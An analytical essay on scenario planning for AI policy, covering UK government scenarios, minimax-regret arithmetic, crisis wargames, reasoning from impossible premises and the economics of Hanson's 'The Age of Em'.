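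The merger also removed a useful combination of very powerful AI and little adoption. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use, and no scenario in the new set has a similar pairing. The office concedes that legal, cultural and organisational barriers could produce such a future. A hospital manager who still works with old computer systems might find it the most realistic one, but would have to write that scenario without help.

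The scores are judgements, not measurements. In the 2026 report, access to AI in "Slow Burn" scores 2 in an appendix but 3 in the main text. This inconsistency is harmless because no calculation uses the score.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) arrived at a rather similar set of scenarios in *Advanced AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They arranged their five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how few organisations control it. The stories run year by year and then split into different endings. In "The Plateau", progress stalls until 2027. In one ending AI becomes cheap, useful and widely trusted, while in the other a late breakthrough reaches hackers through freely downloadable models. An official considering limits on such models would find the limits needless in the first ending and overdue in the second. Officials who ask only how fast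 AI will improve would miss this difference. GO-Science's "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" differ in a similar way, since both score 1 for capability but security holds up in one and fails in the other.

### What departments have done with scenarios

According to the Government Office for Science, departments across the British government have used the scenarios to test policies. Its report describes how staff at the Department of Health and Social Care kept the office's framework but reinterpreted it for their own field. For example, they took "global cooperation" to mean whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it from abroad. They also extended the scenarios further into the future and examined the effects on patients, staff and fairness. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the results were believable. The case study names no policy that the department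 changed as a result.

The Department for Transport commissioned its own scenarios. It plans to try "digital twins", computer models that exchange data with real transport networks, to help manage traffic and respond to emergencies. In *Building A Robust Integrated Transport Digital Twin Programme (ITDT)* (2026), the consultancy Mott MacDonald narrowed a long list of uncertainties to 13 and developed four scenarios for 2030, each starting from three of them. It also devised 11 "wildcards", such as a discrimination claim that leads a court to stop software from rerouting traffic. Department staff then tested the three main parts of the programme against the scenarios and wildcards at a workshop.

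The exercise produced ten "least regrets" changes for the programme to consider. Some are specific enough to be useful, such as caring more about whether data are available than whether they are the best of their kind, and giving staff more capacity to cope with digital failures. The second fits a scenario called "Muddled Management", in which hasty digitisation has left transport fragile and people have gone back to simpler methods. But the list also includes good cybersecurity, which a competent consultant would have recommended without any scenarios. To find out what the scenarios added, the department would have needed a second team to review the same programme without them.

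The 2023 GO-Science report had its own list of "low regret" actions: reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use AI, and building international cooperation. These would probably help in all five scenarios. But an action that helps in every scenario can still be a poor choice if the money would do more good elsewhere, and neither list includes the costs and benefits needed to calculate regret.

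### Working out the regret

Regret is how far a policy's result falls short of the best policy's result in the same future. As an invented example of how to calculate it, suppose a ministry scores the results of three options on a single scale, where higher is better.

| Policy | Result if AI progress is slow | Result if it is rapid | Regret if slow | Regret if rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
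| Wait | 10 | −40 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Build monitoring capacity | 7 | 15 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Impose strict limits now | −5 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

If progress is slow, waiting is the best policy, with a score of 10. Monitoring scores 7, so its regret, the gap between its score and the best one, is 3 points. If progress is rapid, strict limits are best, with a score of 25, and waiting has a regret of 65. Monitoring has the smallest maximum regret, 10 points, although it isn't the best policy in either future. A ministry that wants to avoid the largest mistakes would choose monitoring, without having to estimate how likely rapid progress is.

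A ministry that is willing to use probabilities can check this choice. If p is the chance of rapid progress, each policy's expected value is the average of its two results, weighted by how likely they are:

Wait: 10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p

Monitoring: 7(1 − p) + 15p = 7 + 8p

Strict limits: −5(1 − p) + 25p = −5 + 30p

Monitoring beats waiting when 7 + 8p is greater than 10 − 50p, or when p is above 3/58 (about 5 per cent). It beats strict limits when p is below 12/22 (about 55 per cent). So an adviser who thinks rapid progress has a 10 per cent chance and a colleague who puts it at 50 per cent can both recommend monitoring.

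If the ministry leaves rapid progress out of the table, only the first column of results remains, and waiting looks best. But if the true chance of rapid progress is 30 per cent, waiting has an expected value of −5, compared with 9.4 for monitoring, so the ministry loses 14.4 points on average by waiting. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the omission.

The regret rule can also lead to the opposite mistake, which is acting on a very unlikely future. If p is really 2 per cent, waiting is worth 9, monitoring about 7.2 and strict limits −4.4, so waiting is the best choice. The rule would still select monitoring because it doesn't take probability into account, and it would do so even if the chance were one in a million. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which futures to include in the table.

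The size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. If waiting during rapid progress would score −400 instead of −40, monitoring would beat waiting whenever p was above about 0.7 per cent, so a 2 per cent chance would be more than enough to justify monitoring. People who agree about the odds may therefore still disagree about AI policy because they differ about how bad the worst case would be.

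The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out another weakness of the regret rule in 1954, which is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the answer. Suppose an official adds a crash programme to the table, which scores −30 if progress is slow and 40 if it is rapid. The best result under rapid progress is now 40, so the largest regret for monitoring rises from 10 to 25. The largest regret for strict limits stays at 15, which is now their regret in both futures. The crash programme's own largest regret is 40. The rule therefore switches from monitoring to strict limits, although the scores for both are unchanged. Officials could manipulate a decision by adding such options, so a ministry should check whether its choice stays the same when it removes the more extreme ones.

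### Do officials supply the odds anyway?

Critics of scenarios without probabilities object that nobody can avoid assigning odds. An official who has to divide a budget among several futures gives some more weight than others. If the report provides no weights, the official will make them up, probably without noticing, and nobody else can question them because they aren't written down.

In the health department's exercise, staff treated very capable AI as a baseline assumption. They kept only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", and dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. They may well have been right, given how fast AI has improved since, and the three remaining scenarios put the most strain on a health service. But dropping the other two was still a judgement about what will happen. In the same months, Mott MacDonald, working for the transport department,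 listed a massive and unexpected jump in AI capability among its wildcards, next to a solar disturbance that cripples sensors worldwide. Very capable AI and a sudden jump in capability are not quite the same event, but a minister comparing the two studies would reasonably want to know what odds each team had in mind.

Even the 2026 scenario report contains some odds. The Government Office for Science states that by 2030 AI "will likely" operate more autonomously, and expects a few companies to keep dominating the market. It also suggests that officials might prioritise actions common to more than one scenario. This treats scenarios as votes, but the number of scenarios of each kind depends on how the office divided up the possibilities. Two of the five scenarios in the 2023 set had the top score for capability, but only one of the five in the 2026 set does, mainly because the office merged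 the two. Someone who gave the scenarios in each set equal weight would have cut their estimate of the chance of extremely capable AI from 40 to 20 per cent, even though AI advanced much faster in that period than the slowest 2023 scenario had allowed.

Officials may also focus too much on one scenario. In a study by Phadnis and colleagues, transport planners changed their minds about an investment depending on how it performed in the single scenario they had received. A vivid story can also make the events it describes seem more likely. In the invented table, a rise in probability from 3 to 8 per cent would change the best policy from waiting to monitoring.

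Defenders of scenarios can reply that a decision seldom needs precise odds. The ministry in the example only has to know whether the chance of rapid progress is below 5 per cent, above 55 per cent or somewhere between. People who disagree on a precise forecast can often agree on which of these ranges is right. The ministry can also use the thresholds to decide when to pay for better forecasts, since an estimate near 5 per cent needs more work than one near 25.

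This reply is convincing only if someone calculates the thresholds, which neither GO-Science nor Mott MacDonald did. Leaving out probabilities makes sense while people are inventing futures, because early estimates might discourage them from exploring the stranger ones. When officials choose a policy, they would do better to write down rough odds so that colleagues can challenge them.

### Robust decision making

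Most real decisions need more than two columns. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed robust decision making, a method for handling thousands of them (*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, 2003). Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model many times, changing the uncertain assumptions on each run. They search the results for combinations of assumptions that make the plan fail, then change the plan to protect it against those failures and run it again. Officials discuss probabilities only at the end, when they can ask whether a specific set of dangerous conditions is likely enough to justify the cost of protection.

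RAND researchers used the method to test the long-term plan of a water agency in southern California. The plan became very expensive mainly when rainfall declined, climate change reduced the water available from elsewhere, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency's managers could see which conditions to watch for without having to agree on a climate forecast.

The invented table shows the same idea on a small scale. Monitoring scores 15 under rapid progress, but only if the government acts quickly once it sees danger. If officials are slow to act, the score will be lower. Monitoring has the smallest maximum regret only while that score is above 10, because below 10 its largest regret exceeds the 15 points for strict limits. The plan therefore depends on how fast the government can react, which a ministry could test with a drill before spending anything on monitoring.

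Robust decision making needs a model that connects policies to results. Engineers have reasonably good models of rivers and reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of a society with very advanced AI. If the model leaves out something important, running it thousands of times won't correct the omission.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tried using stories where such a model is missing. They took short scenarios, averaging 342 words, about harms that AI might do through the media, such as political manipulation. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation, which can be combined in 2³¹, or just over two billion, ways. A language model rewrote the scenarios as if a given combination were in force. Another model, adjusted to match ratings by members of the public,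 then scored how serious and how widespread the harm now seemed. A search program looked for combinations that did well on a formula:

Overall score = α × (harm reduction) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

The weights α, β and γ represent how much a policymaker cares about each part. With equal weights, the program selected only a few cheap and popular measures, but when harm reduction had the largest weight, it selected many more. This helps show officials how their priorities affect the answer, and the program covers far more combinations than a workshop could.

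The method can't show which policies work. Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived, not actual, harm reduction. A language model asked to rewrite a story with a policy in force may just describe the policy succeeding, whereas an engineer who runs a reservoir model can at least get a result that contradicts what they expected. The researchers recommend their method for deciding which policies deserve a proper evaluation, and on this evidence it shouldn't be used for more than that.

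### What experiments have measured

Scenario planning could still improve decisions by improving how planners think, whether or not the individual scenarios come true. Experiments offer some support for this, though nearly all of them measure judgements rather than decisions. The wider margins that Paul Schoemaker's business students set around their estimates in 1993 made them less likely to leave a column out of the table, which helps if people start out overconfident. But wider margins don't show that anyone would choose a better policy.

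Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf studied decisions more directly in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013). Their experiment with management students tested framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as gains instead of losses. Scenario planning reduced the bias and raised the students' scores for decision quality. The comparison with other students makes this better evidence than a before-and-after study. However, the students were working on a classroom exercise, so there were no real outcomes to show whether they had chosen well.

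The experts in the transport workshops came to favour flexible investments, which the regret rule often selects, as it did with monitoring in the invented table. But flexibility costs money, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was worth the price in those cases. In the forecasting tournament, scenario training improved accuracy, measured against real events, but nobody had to choose a policy.

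There is fair evidence that scenarios change how people think and some that they reduce particular errors, but very little about results. An experiment could measure results and also test the critics' objection. Researchers could give two groups of officials the same set of scenarios without odds, ask one group to write down rough odds, and have both choose policies for a simulated country. If the group that wrote down odds did better, GO-Science would have good reason to include likelihoods in its scenarios.

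### Crisis exercises

Officials can also act out a scenario. On 22 and 23 June 2001, senior American figures met at Andrews Air Force Base for Dark Winter, an exercise about a terrorist smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002), by Tara O'Toole, Michael Mair and Thomas Inglesby, who helped create the exercise, describes what happened. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. After 13 days in the game, they faced 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, and the disease was still spreading.

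The players learned that they didn't know much about such an attack or their options for responding. They depended on information from doctors and public health officials that arrived slowly or not at all. Federal and state leaders wanted different things, and it wasn't always clear who had the authority to decide. Exercises expose such problems well because people who must act together soon find out what they have failed to arrange. People can write "consult the governor" into a plan without noticing that the governor will refuse.

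Other lessons depended on numbers that the designers had chosen, such as their assumption that each early case would infect ten other people. Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention assumed three in a model they published the same year. If nobody intervenes, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection at the higher rate, but only 27 at the lower. Meltzer and colleagues concluded that 40 million doses of vaccine should be enough. By the end of 2001 the government had decided to buy enough for every American. The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came between Dark Winter and that decision, so nobody can say how much of the decision was due to the exercise.

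In an exercise of this kind, disaster is certain, so the players see only the column of the regret table in which the worst has happened, and every precaution looks cheap. They can learn what would run out first or which law is unclear, but not how much to spend on preparing, because that also depends on how likely an attack is and what else the money could buy. An organiser could partly correct this by running a second session in which no attack comes and the players have to defend the cost of the stockpile to taxpayers.

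Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI, has less fixed events. Teams of players represent governments and AI companies, and decide over several rounds what to research, whom to cooperate with and how much to spend on safety. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years. It reports that races between teams often made the situation less stable, that players frequently reached international agreements but found them hard to maintain, and that stolen technology and unexpected crises could change the outcome.

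A pattern that recurs across forty-three games can't be due to a single rash player, but it may be due to the rules. If the designers reward research quickly and safety work slowly, intelligent players will race, whether or not real governments would. To test this, the designers could change one rule at a time and see whether the pattern persists. The published lessons also come from the people who ran the games, and don't compare the players with people who spent the same hours on an ordinary briefing.

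RAND has run exercises about crises involving artificial general intelligence. In one, Robot Insurgency, participants play members of the American National Security Council after a deadly cyberattack that AI agents appear to have carried out. The players' preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state, criminals or an AI acting by itself, and they had no quick way to find out who was responsible. Knowing this, a government could train investigators and arrange emergency contacts with AI companies and rival powers before any such attack. These preparations would also help after an ordinary cyberattack, so their value doesn't depend much on how likely the exercise's scenario is.

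RAND did not test whether participants would handle a real crisis better than officials who hadn't taken part. No one can stage a real crisis, but organisers could invite the same people back a year later, give them a different emergency, and compare them with newcomers on how quickly they identify the attacker and whether they know whom to call. They could also check whether anyone had made the arrangements found to be missing during the first exercise.

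## When is a premise too distant or impossible to reason from?

RAND's exercise about a cyberattack by AI agents was useful whether or not its premise ever comes true. Other imagined futures depend more on their premises, such as the premise that people can copy minds like files. Debates about these futures would be more useful if both sides asked in what sense the premise is impossible and which conclusions would hold without it. Often, critics call the futures impossible and defenders reply that nobody has proved it.

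### Impossible in what sense?

A logically impossible premise contradicts itself, sometimes in a way that is hard to spot. Suppose regulators in a novel own an inspector program that can always correctly predict whether any other program will ever do something forbidden. Reasoning that Alan Turing published in 1936 rules this out, regardless of budget or future inventions. A programmer could write a program that runs the inspector on its own code and then does the opposite of what the inspector predicts.

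A physically impossible premise is logically consistent but breaks a law of nature. For example, the spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels travel faster than light, which present physics rules out. Physicists might be wrong about that, but nobody will find a mistake that makes the perfect inspector possible.

Some premises break no law of nature but are still impossible in practice. One example is a chatbot that, instead of thinking, looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation. Even if conversations were only 1,000 characters long and used only 26 letters and the space, there would be 27^1000 of them, or about 10^1431, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) distinguishes physical possibility, which is what the laws of nature allow, from technical possibility, which is what people can build. He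 complains that promoters of new technologies often assume the two are the same.

Other premises are merely remote. Nobody has copied a human brain into a computer, but no known law of nature forbids it, and engineers can at least describe the steps. Hopster's *Future value change* uses the term "real possibilities" for whatever could develop from the state of the world at a given date. A real possibility is more remote the harder it would be to bring about, but unlike a logical impossibility, it can become less remote over time, as the Moon landing did.

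People are poor judges of whether a premise is too distant or impossible when they rely on imagination alone. *Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future* uses cases from the philosophy of science to argue that we often can't conceive of the alternatives that matter, so failing to see how something could happen is weak evidence that it can't. Being able to picture something is also weak evidence that it's possible. *The Possibility Bias Is Not Justified* argues that philosophers demand a lot of argument before they accept that something is necessary, but assert very peculiar possibilities with little or none.

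Hopster suggests a stricter test for scenarios, under which a realistic possibility needs some positive support, such as a mechanism that could produce it or a historical precedent. Being unable to rule a future out isn't enough, because we also can't rule out absurd futures, such as a society whose members value only the pleasure of scratching their knees. Scientists take the prospect of drastic long-term climate change seriously partly because the geological record contains precedents such as mass extinctions and large rises in sea level.

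### Reasoning from the impossible

Sentences that begin with an impossible "if" pose a puzzle for philosophers. On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, "if A were true, C would be true" is true when C holds in the possible situations where A is true and which otherwise differ least from reality. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, so nothing can make the sentence false and it is automatically true. If a perfect inspector is impossible, then, the account counts both "if regulators had a perfect inspector, the public would be safer" and "if regulators had a perfect inspector, the public would be in more danger" as true.

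This seems wrong, because some sentences of this kind appear informative and others plainly false. The philosopher Daniel Nolan gives the example of Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had found a way to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians later proved that nobody can. Nolan says that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. Hardly anyone would accept the opposite claim, that they would have cared, but the standard account makes both claims true.

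Nolan would extend the account to include impossible situations, some of which are more like reality than others. Timothy Williamson defends the standard account and thinks our intuitions mislead us. Once we accept "if A, then C", we normally reject "if A, then not C". This habit works well when A is possible, but he thinks we keep following it when A is impossible, where it no longer applies.

Policymakers needn't wait for philosophers to agree, because they can often replace an impossible premise with a possible one and check which conclusions still hold. If regulators had a perfect inspector, they would still need the legal power to make companies hand over their programs. They would also need that power with an imperfect inspector that works on most of the programs companies actually write, so this conclusion still holds. The conclusion that no dangerous program would ever reach the public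 does not, because it depends on the inspector being perfect. Similarly, a reader can take faster-than-light travel out of the Culture novels and still ask whether people would find life worthwhile if benevolent machines did everything important.

Many premises that sound impossible only conflict with how things came about. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki, 2020) describes a colony of bacteria that doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. At that growth rate, there could not have been 8,000 bacteria instead of 4,000 at that point, yet anyone can work out that 8,000 would have become 16,000 an hour later. We can reason from the impossible number because we change only that number and apply the usual rule from then on. Many AI scenarios similarly start with a capable machine in a particular year, without explaining how anyone built it, and then describe how employers or armies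 would react. The reasoning about those reactions can be sound even if the starting date is unrealistic.

### What else has to change

A writer who changes one fact about the world has to decide what else to change. Virmajoki asks what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have had bread. If he hadn't been shopping, there would have been no bread either. "What if Britain had no advanced AI in 2035?" is ambiguous in the same way. If Parliament had banned it, other countries would still have it, but if the technology had stalled, nobody would.

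A scenario's background assumptions must be able to stay true if its premise is true. Philosophers call this requirement co-tenability, a term from Nelson Goodman. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, illustrates it with a famous mistake by the economic historian Robert Fogel. Fogel argued that without railways, the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century, partly because inventors would have developed the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology to build cars could also have built railways. Fogel could have answered, as Levy notes, by supposing that laws or political pressure had kept railways out, but then he would have had to explain why they didn't keep cars out too.

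AI scenarios can fail in the same way. Suppose that in a story set in 2040, machines do nearly all paid work, but the government still funds pensions from a tax on wages. Hardly anybody earns a wage, so the writer has to find another source of money or let the pensions shrink. Checking for co-tenability doesn't require an opinion on how likely the premise is, which makes it one of the easiest ways to improve a scenario.

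Historians and political scientists also limit how far the premise may depart from reality. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin recommend a "minimal rewrite", which changes as few well-established facts as possible. Supposing that Archduke Franz Ferdinand survived his visit to Sarajevo in 1914 meets this standard, since the assassins came close to failing. Supposing that the Soviet Union was a democracy in 1945 does not, because whatever might have made it democratic would have changed so much else that, in Levy's view, nobody could trace the effects of democracy alone. Levy also stresses that the rule applies only to the premise, so a small change, such as a missed shot, can still have enormous consequences.

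Larger rewrites still have uses. Levy contrasts minimal rewrites with "miracle" counterfactuals, which don't explain how the imagined world could have come about. Researchers use these to work out what a theory implies or to expose a double standard. Virmajoki argues that a far-fetched change can reveal a genuine cause, and that the main problem is practical, because we have few real cases to compare it with.

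*The Rise of the Futurists*, a report for the American think tank Brookings (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), adapts these rules for people who plan for AI in war. It recommends a "minimal rewrite of the future", which avoids heroic assumptions about the path of technology. It also recommends limiting events to what governments and armed forces can do, so that a scenario allows for years of testing and purchasing before an army uses a new system. But it advises against timid scenarios, because people learn little from a scenario that contains nothing new.

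The rule is harder to apply to the future than to the past. A historian who imagines that Archduke Franz Ferdinand survived knows what happened and can count the changes. Planners have no such record, so they can only compare a scenario with what they expect. If their expectations are wrong, the rule will lead them to favour scenarios that share the mistake.

### When "if" turns into "then"

A remote premise can also mislead when people forget that it is only a possibility. Nordmann calls this the "if and then" syndrome and describes it in debates about the ethics of new technology. Someone begins with a possibility, such as a device that connects brains to computers, and goes on to a consequence that demands attention now, such as a threat to the privacy of our thoughts. By the second half of the sentence, the speaker is treating the device as something we must prepare for.

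His most striking example is about ageing. If we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. This turns a question about an imagined future into an accusation against people in the present, without showing that the research is likely to succeed.

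Trends make the slide easier. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words on a computer. Users managed 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40, about five letters, a few years later. At that rate, according to the minutes, the devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from steering a device by concentration to communicating thoughts. The forecast missed its date, but it was less foolish than he suggested. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported an implant that let a paralysed woman communicate at 62 words a minute, a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann was right about communicating thoughts, though, because the implant detected her attempts to speak rather than reading her thoughts.

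Nordmann's main practical objection is that ethical concern is scarce, and people waste it on "incredible futures" when present technologies need attention. He mentions deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors and severe depression but can also alter a patient's mood. He contrasts speculative ethics with the debate on global warming, where politicians and the public satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible before looking for ways to slow it. He would still allow strange scenarios. Philosophers have always used them to find out what people value, he says, but "they do not take them seriously enough to believe them".

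Nordmann's case is weakest in the example closest to AI policy. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann compared this to the tactics of creationists, who demand equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof. He accused Bostrom of treating both outcomes as equally likely because neither was certain. But Bostrom concluded only that it was important to consider the possibility of human-level AI, which is compatible with thinking it fairly unlikely. Twenty years later, the British government's scenarios include one in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks by 2030.

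Defenders of speculation also reply that likelihood shouldn't determine how much attention a scenario gets. Even an unlikely outcome may deserve some preparation if it would be bad enough, and an ethicist who always waits for a technology to arrive can advise only on what scientists have already done. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't excuse anyone from saying how unlikely the outcome is. Nordmann objected mostly to people who drop the "if" and treat a possibility as a fact. Someone who writes "there is perhaps a 2 per cent chance of this, and it would be terrible" is still treating it as a possibility.

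Grunwald takes a middle position. He accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. But he would call it "explorative philosophy", not applied ethics, which has to guide decisions. The distinction would help officials ask whether a report is meant to prompt a decision or only a discussion.

Stoner shows how a distant premise can still bear on a present decision. In Eileen Gunn's story "Stable Strategies for Middle Management", an office worker called Margaret buys radical genetic enhancements to help her get promoted, and readers can see that the enhancements are unlikely to make her life better. Stoner argues that our situation is similar enough to Margaret's for the story to support the conclusion that radical enhancement would probably be a mistake for us too. The argument depends on whether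 people today misjudge what would make them happy, as Margaret does, not on when such enhancements go on sale. Psychologists can investigate such misjudgments now.

### Arguments from mere possibility

People often argue for or against an action because it could lead to a good or bad result, without asking how likely that result is. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls these "mere possibility arguments". He doesn't think they are always mistaken. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and puts it to his head for fun, nobody has any reason to think it is loaded, but the possibility that it is loaded is a good enough reason not to pull the trigger.

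But anyone can produce endless arguments of this kind. Almost any action could start a chain of quarrels that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson therefore proposes two tests.

The test of alternative effects is to check whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Critics of nanotechnology warned that it could lead to insect-sized flying robots that armies would use to attack. But if such robots are possible, governments could also use them to gather intelligence, and countries that know more about each other's forces may be less likely to fight. The critic might answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and the defender might reply that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson doesn't settle the dispute, but he values the test because it makes both sides explain their assumptions. The pistol argument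 passes easily because no benefit of pulling the trigger could outweigh a death.

The test of alternative causes is whether the feared or hoped-for result is just as plausible without the action. Some people opposed nanotechnology because it could widen the gap between rich and poor, but so could any useful technology, including whatever researchers would develop with the money instead. Similarly, supporters promised that nanotechnology could make it cheap to remove salt from seawater. Nobody knew whether nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else would do this, so the promise was a reason to fund research in general but not nanotechnology in particular.

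A proposal to license the most powerful AI models shows how the tests would work. An opponent says that licensing could let a few companies dominate the market. A supporter replies that a serious accident with an unlicensed model could frighten legislators into passing rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, which would have the same result. If the two routes to domination are equally plausible, the objection fails the test of alternative causes. If the opponent has evidence that licensing favoured large firms in other industries, the routes are no longer equally plausible, and the objection rests on more than mere possibility.

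Hansson's method has the same limit, because both tests depend on judging that one possibility is "not less plausible" than another, which requires at least a rough comparison of likelihoods. An equal and opposite possibility also only cancels the original argument. As Hansson points out in a note, it doesn't prove that we should do the opposite.

### What *The Age of Em* needs

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* is a good test case for these ideas because its premise is remote but its reasoning is mostly conventional. Hanson assumes that engineers will be able to scan a particular person's brain in fine detail, model how each type of brain cell behaves, and run the result on a fast computer. The resulting emulation, or "em", thinks and feels roughly as the original person did. He also assumes that this happens before anyone builds human-level AI by another route. He uses standard economics and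 findings from other sciences to predict how ems would work and live.

His best-known conclusion is that wages would collapse. Suppose a human accountant earns £30 an hour and an equally good em costs £2 an hour to run, including computer hardware, electricity and cooling. A business that makes another copy can gain up to £28 an hour. Other businesses do the same, and the wage falls as more accountants become available for hire. Making copies remains profitable until the wage is close to £2, and by then a human accountant can't earn much more than that either. In the past, high wages could not increase the number of workers nearly so fast, because people take about twenty years to raise and train.

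This argument would work equally well for AI software trained on text, as long as each copy was cheap and could replace an accountant. Other conclusions depend much more on the emulations being human.

| Conclusion | Does it need emulated people? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall close to the cost of running a worker | No | Cheap copies that can do most jobs, and competition |
| The economy doubles every month or so | No | Workers that factories can produce as fast as other machines |
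| Humans who own no property lose their income | No | Falling wages, and no government support |
| Most workers are copies of fewer than a thousand people | Yes | Employers choosing the best scanned individuals |
| Workers fall in love, get tired and look forward to retiring | Yes | A human brain's needs and habits |
| Ending a short-lived copy may be like killing someone | Not necessarily | Minds whose lives matter to them |
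| Humans with investments live comfortably | Partly | Workers that respect human property |

Co-tenability is most in doubt in the last row. Hanson's ems vastly outnumber ordinary humans, and many of them think about a thousand times as fast. He expects them to leave human property alone, partly because they rely on the same laws to protect their own. That is reasonable for minds that remember growing up as humans and share our ideas about ownership. Anyone who applies the conclusion to another kind of AI has to give a new reason why the machines, or whoever controls them, would respect retired people's savings.

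Even the conclusions that depend only on cheap copied labour assume more than the ability to copy workers. If computer chips were scarce, running a copied worker would cost more and wages would stop falling sooner. If customers insisted on human nurses, nurses' wages would hold up. A government could tax the copies or limit their number. Hanson's economics is useful because officials can use it to identify which of these conditions matter, and they can monitor all of them without deciding whether anyone will ever emulate a brain.

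AI has so far advanced through trained models rather than scanned brains, so Hanson's assumption that brain emulation would come first looks much less likely than it did in 2016. Policymakers should therefore take his chapters on wages and growth more seriously than those on the private lives of emulated minds.

### How much rests on the premise

A short formula shows how much a conclusion depends on its premise. If A is the premise and C the conclusion, then:

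P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the premise, A, is that brain emulation arrives by some agreed date, and the conclusion, C, is that most wages collapse by then. P(C|A) is the probability of C if A is true, and P(C|not A) is its probability if A is false. For illustration, assume that emulation has a 5 per cent chance of arriving by that date and would make the collapse 90 per cent likely.

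Someone who thinks that ordinary AI could easily cause the same collapse might put P(C|not A) at 40 per cent. Then:

P(C) = 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.425

Someone who thinks that only emulation is at all likely to do it might put P(C|not A) at 1 per cent:

P(C) = 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0545

The two people agree completely about emulation, but one thinks there is a 42.5 per cent chance that wages will collapse and the other about 5.5 per cent. If a neuroscientist proved emulation impossible, the first person's estimate would fall only to 40 per cent, while the second's would fall to 1 per cent. An expert who dismisses *The Age of Em* because nobody can scan a brain therefore gives the second person an excellent reason to stop worrying about wages, but gives the first almost none.

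If premise A is impossible, P(A) is zero, so the first term of the formula disappears and the whole probability of C comes from situations in which A is false. A story with an impossible premise can therefore help us judge real prospects only if it draws attention to something that could also happen without the premise. For example, the story of the perfect inspector can remind regulators that they have no right to see the code.

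A low probability can still justify action when the possible loss is large, as in the ministry's choice between waiting and monitoring. If a disaster would cause a loss of 10,000 units and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, a precaution that halves that chance saves 50 units on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking if it uses 20 units.

There is a limit to what a precaution against an unlikely disaster is worth. Montgomery and Nelson criticise the "one percent doctrine", the journalist Ron Suskind's name for Vice-President Dick Cheney's approach to terrorism after 2001. Under the doctrine, the American government was to treat a 1 per cent chance of a grave threat as a certainty. If a disaster would cause a loss of 10,000 units and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, a precaution that halves the loss is worth 50 units. Treating the disaster as certain makes the precaution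 seem worth 5,000. Montgomery and Nelson connect this way of thinking with the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons programmes.

The calculation also becomes unreliable when the probability is so small that nobody has any evidence for it. Anyone can invent a disaster large enough to dominate the calculation even at a chance of one in a billion. But at that level, nobody knows whether a precaution makes the disaster slightly more or less likely, and Hansson's test of alternative effects will usually produce an equally plausible story in which the precaution does harm. Large stakes justify looking for evidence about a small probability, but they can't replace that evidence.

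### A rule that excluded too much

The minimal rewrite rule should itself be tested. In November 2020 Montgomery and Nelson listed kinds of AI prediction that would break it, including those that depended on computer chips improving faster than their long-standing trend, a near-term breakthrough in the scale of quantum computing, an imminent "singularity" in which technological progress escapes human control, or machine-learning methods that did not yet exist. They had some reason for caution. They cite Yudkowsky, who admitted that he had once given a 90 per cent chance to human-level AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, and that he no longer knew where he had got the numbers.

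Six years later, AI can do things that a planner who followed the list would have struggled to put in a scenario. In March 2025, it succeeded half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person about an hour, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the equivalent figure for publicly available models is now up to 27 hours. Developers achieved this partly with methods they did not have in 2020, such as training language models to reason at length before they answer.

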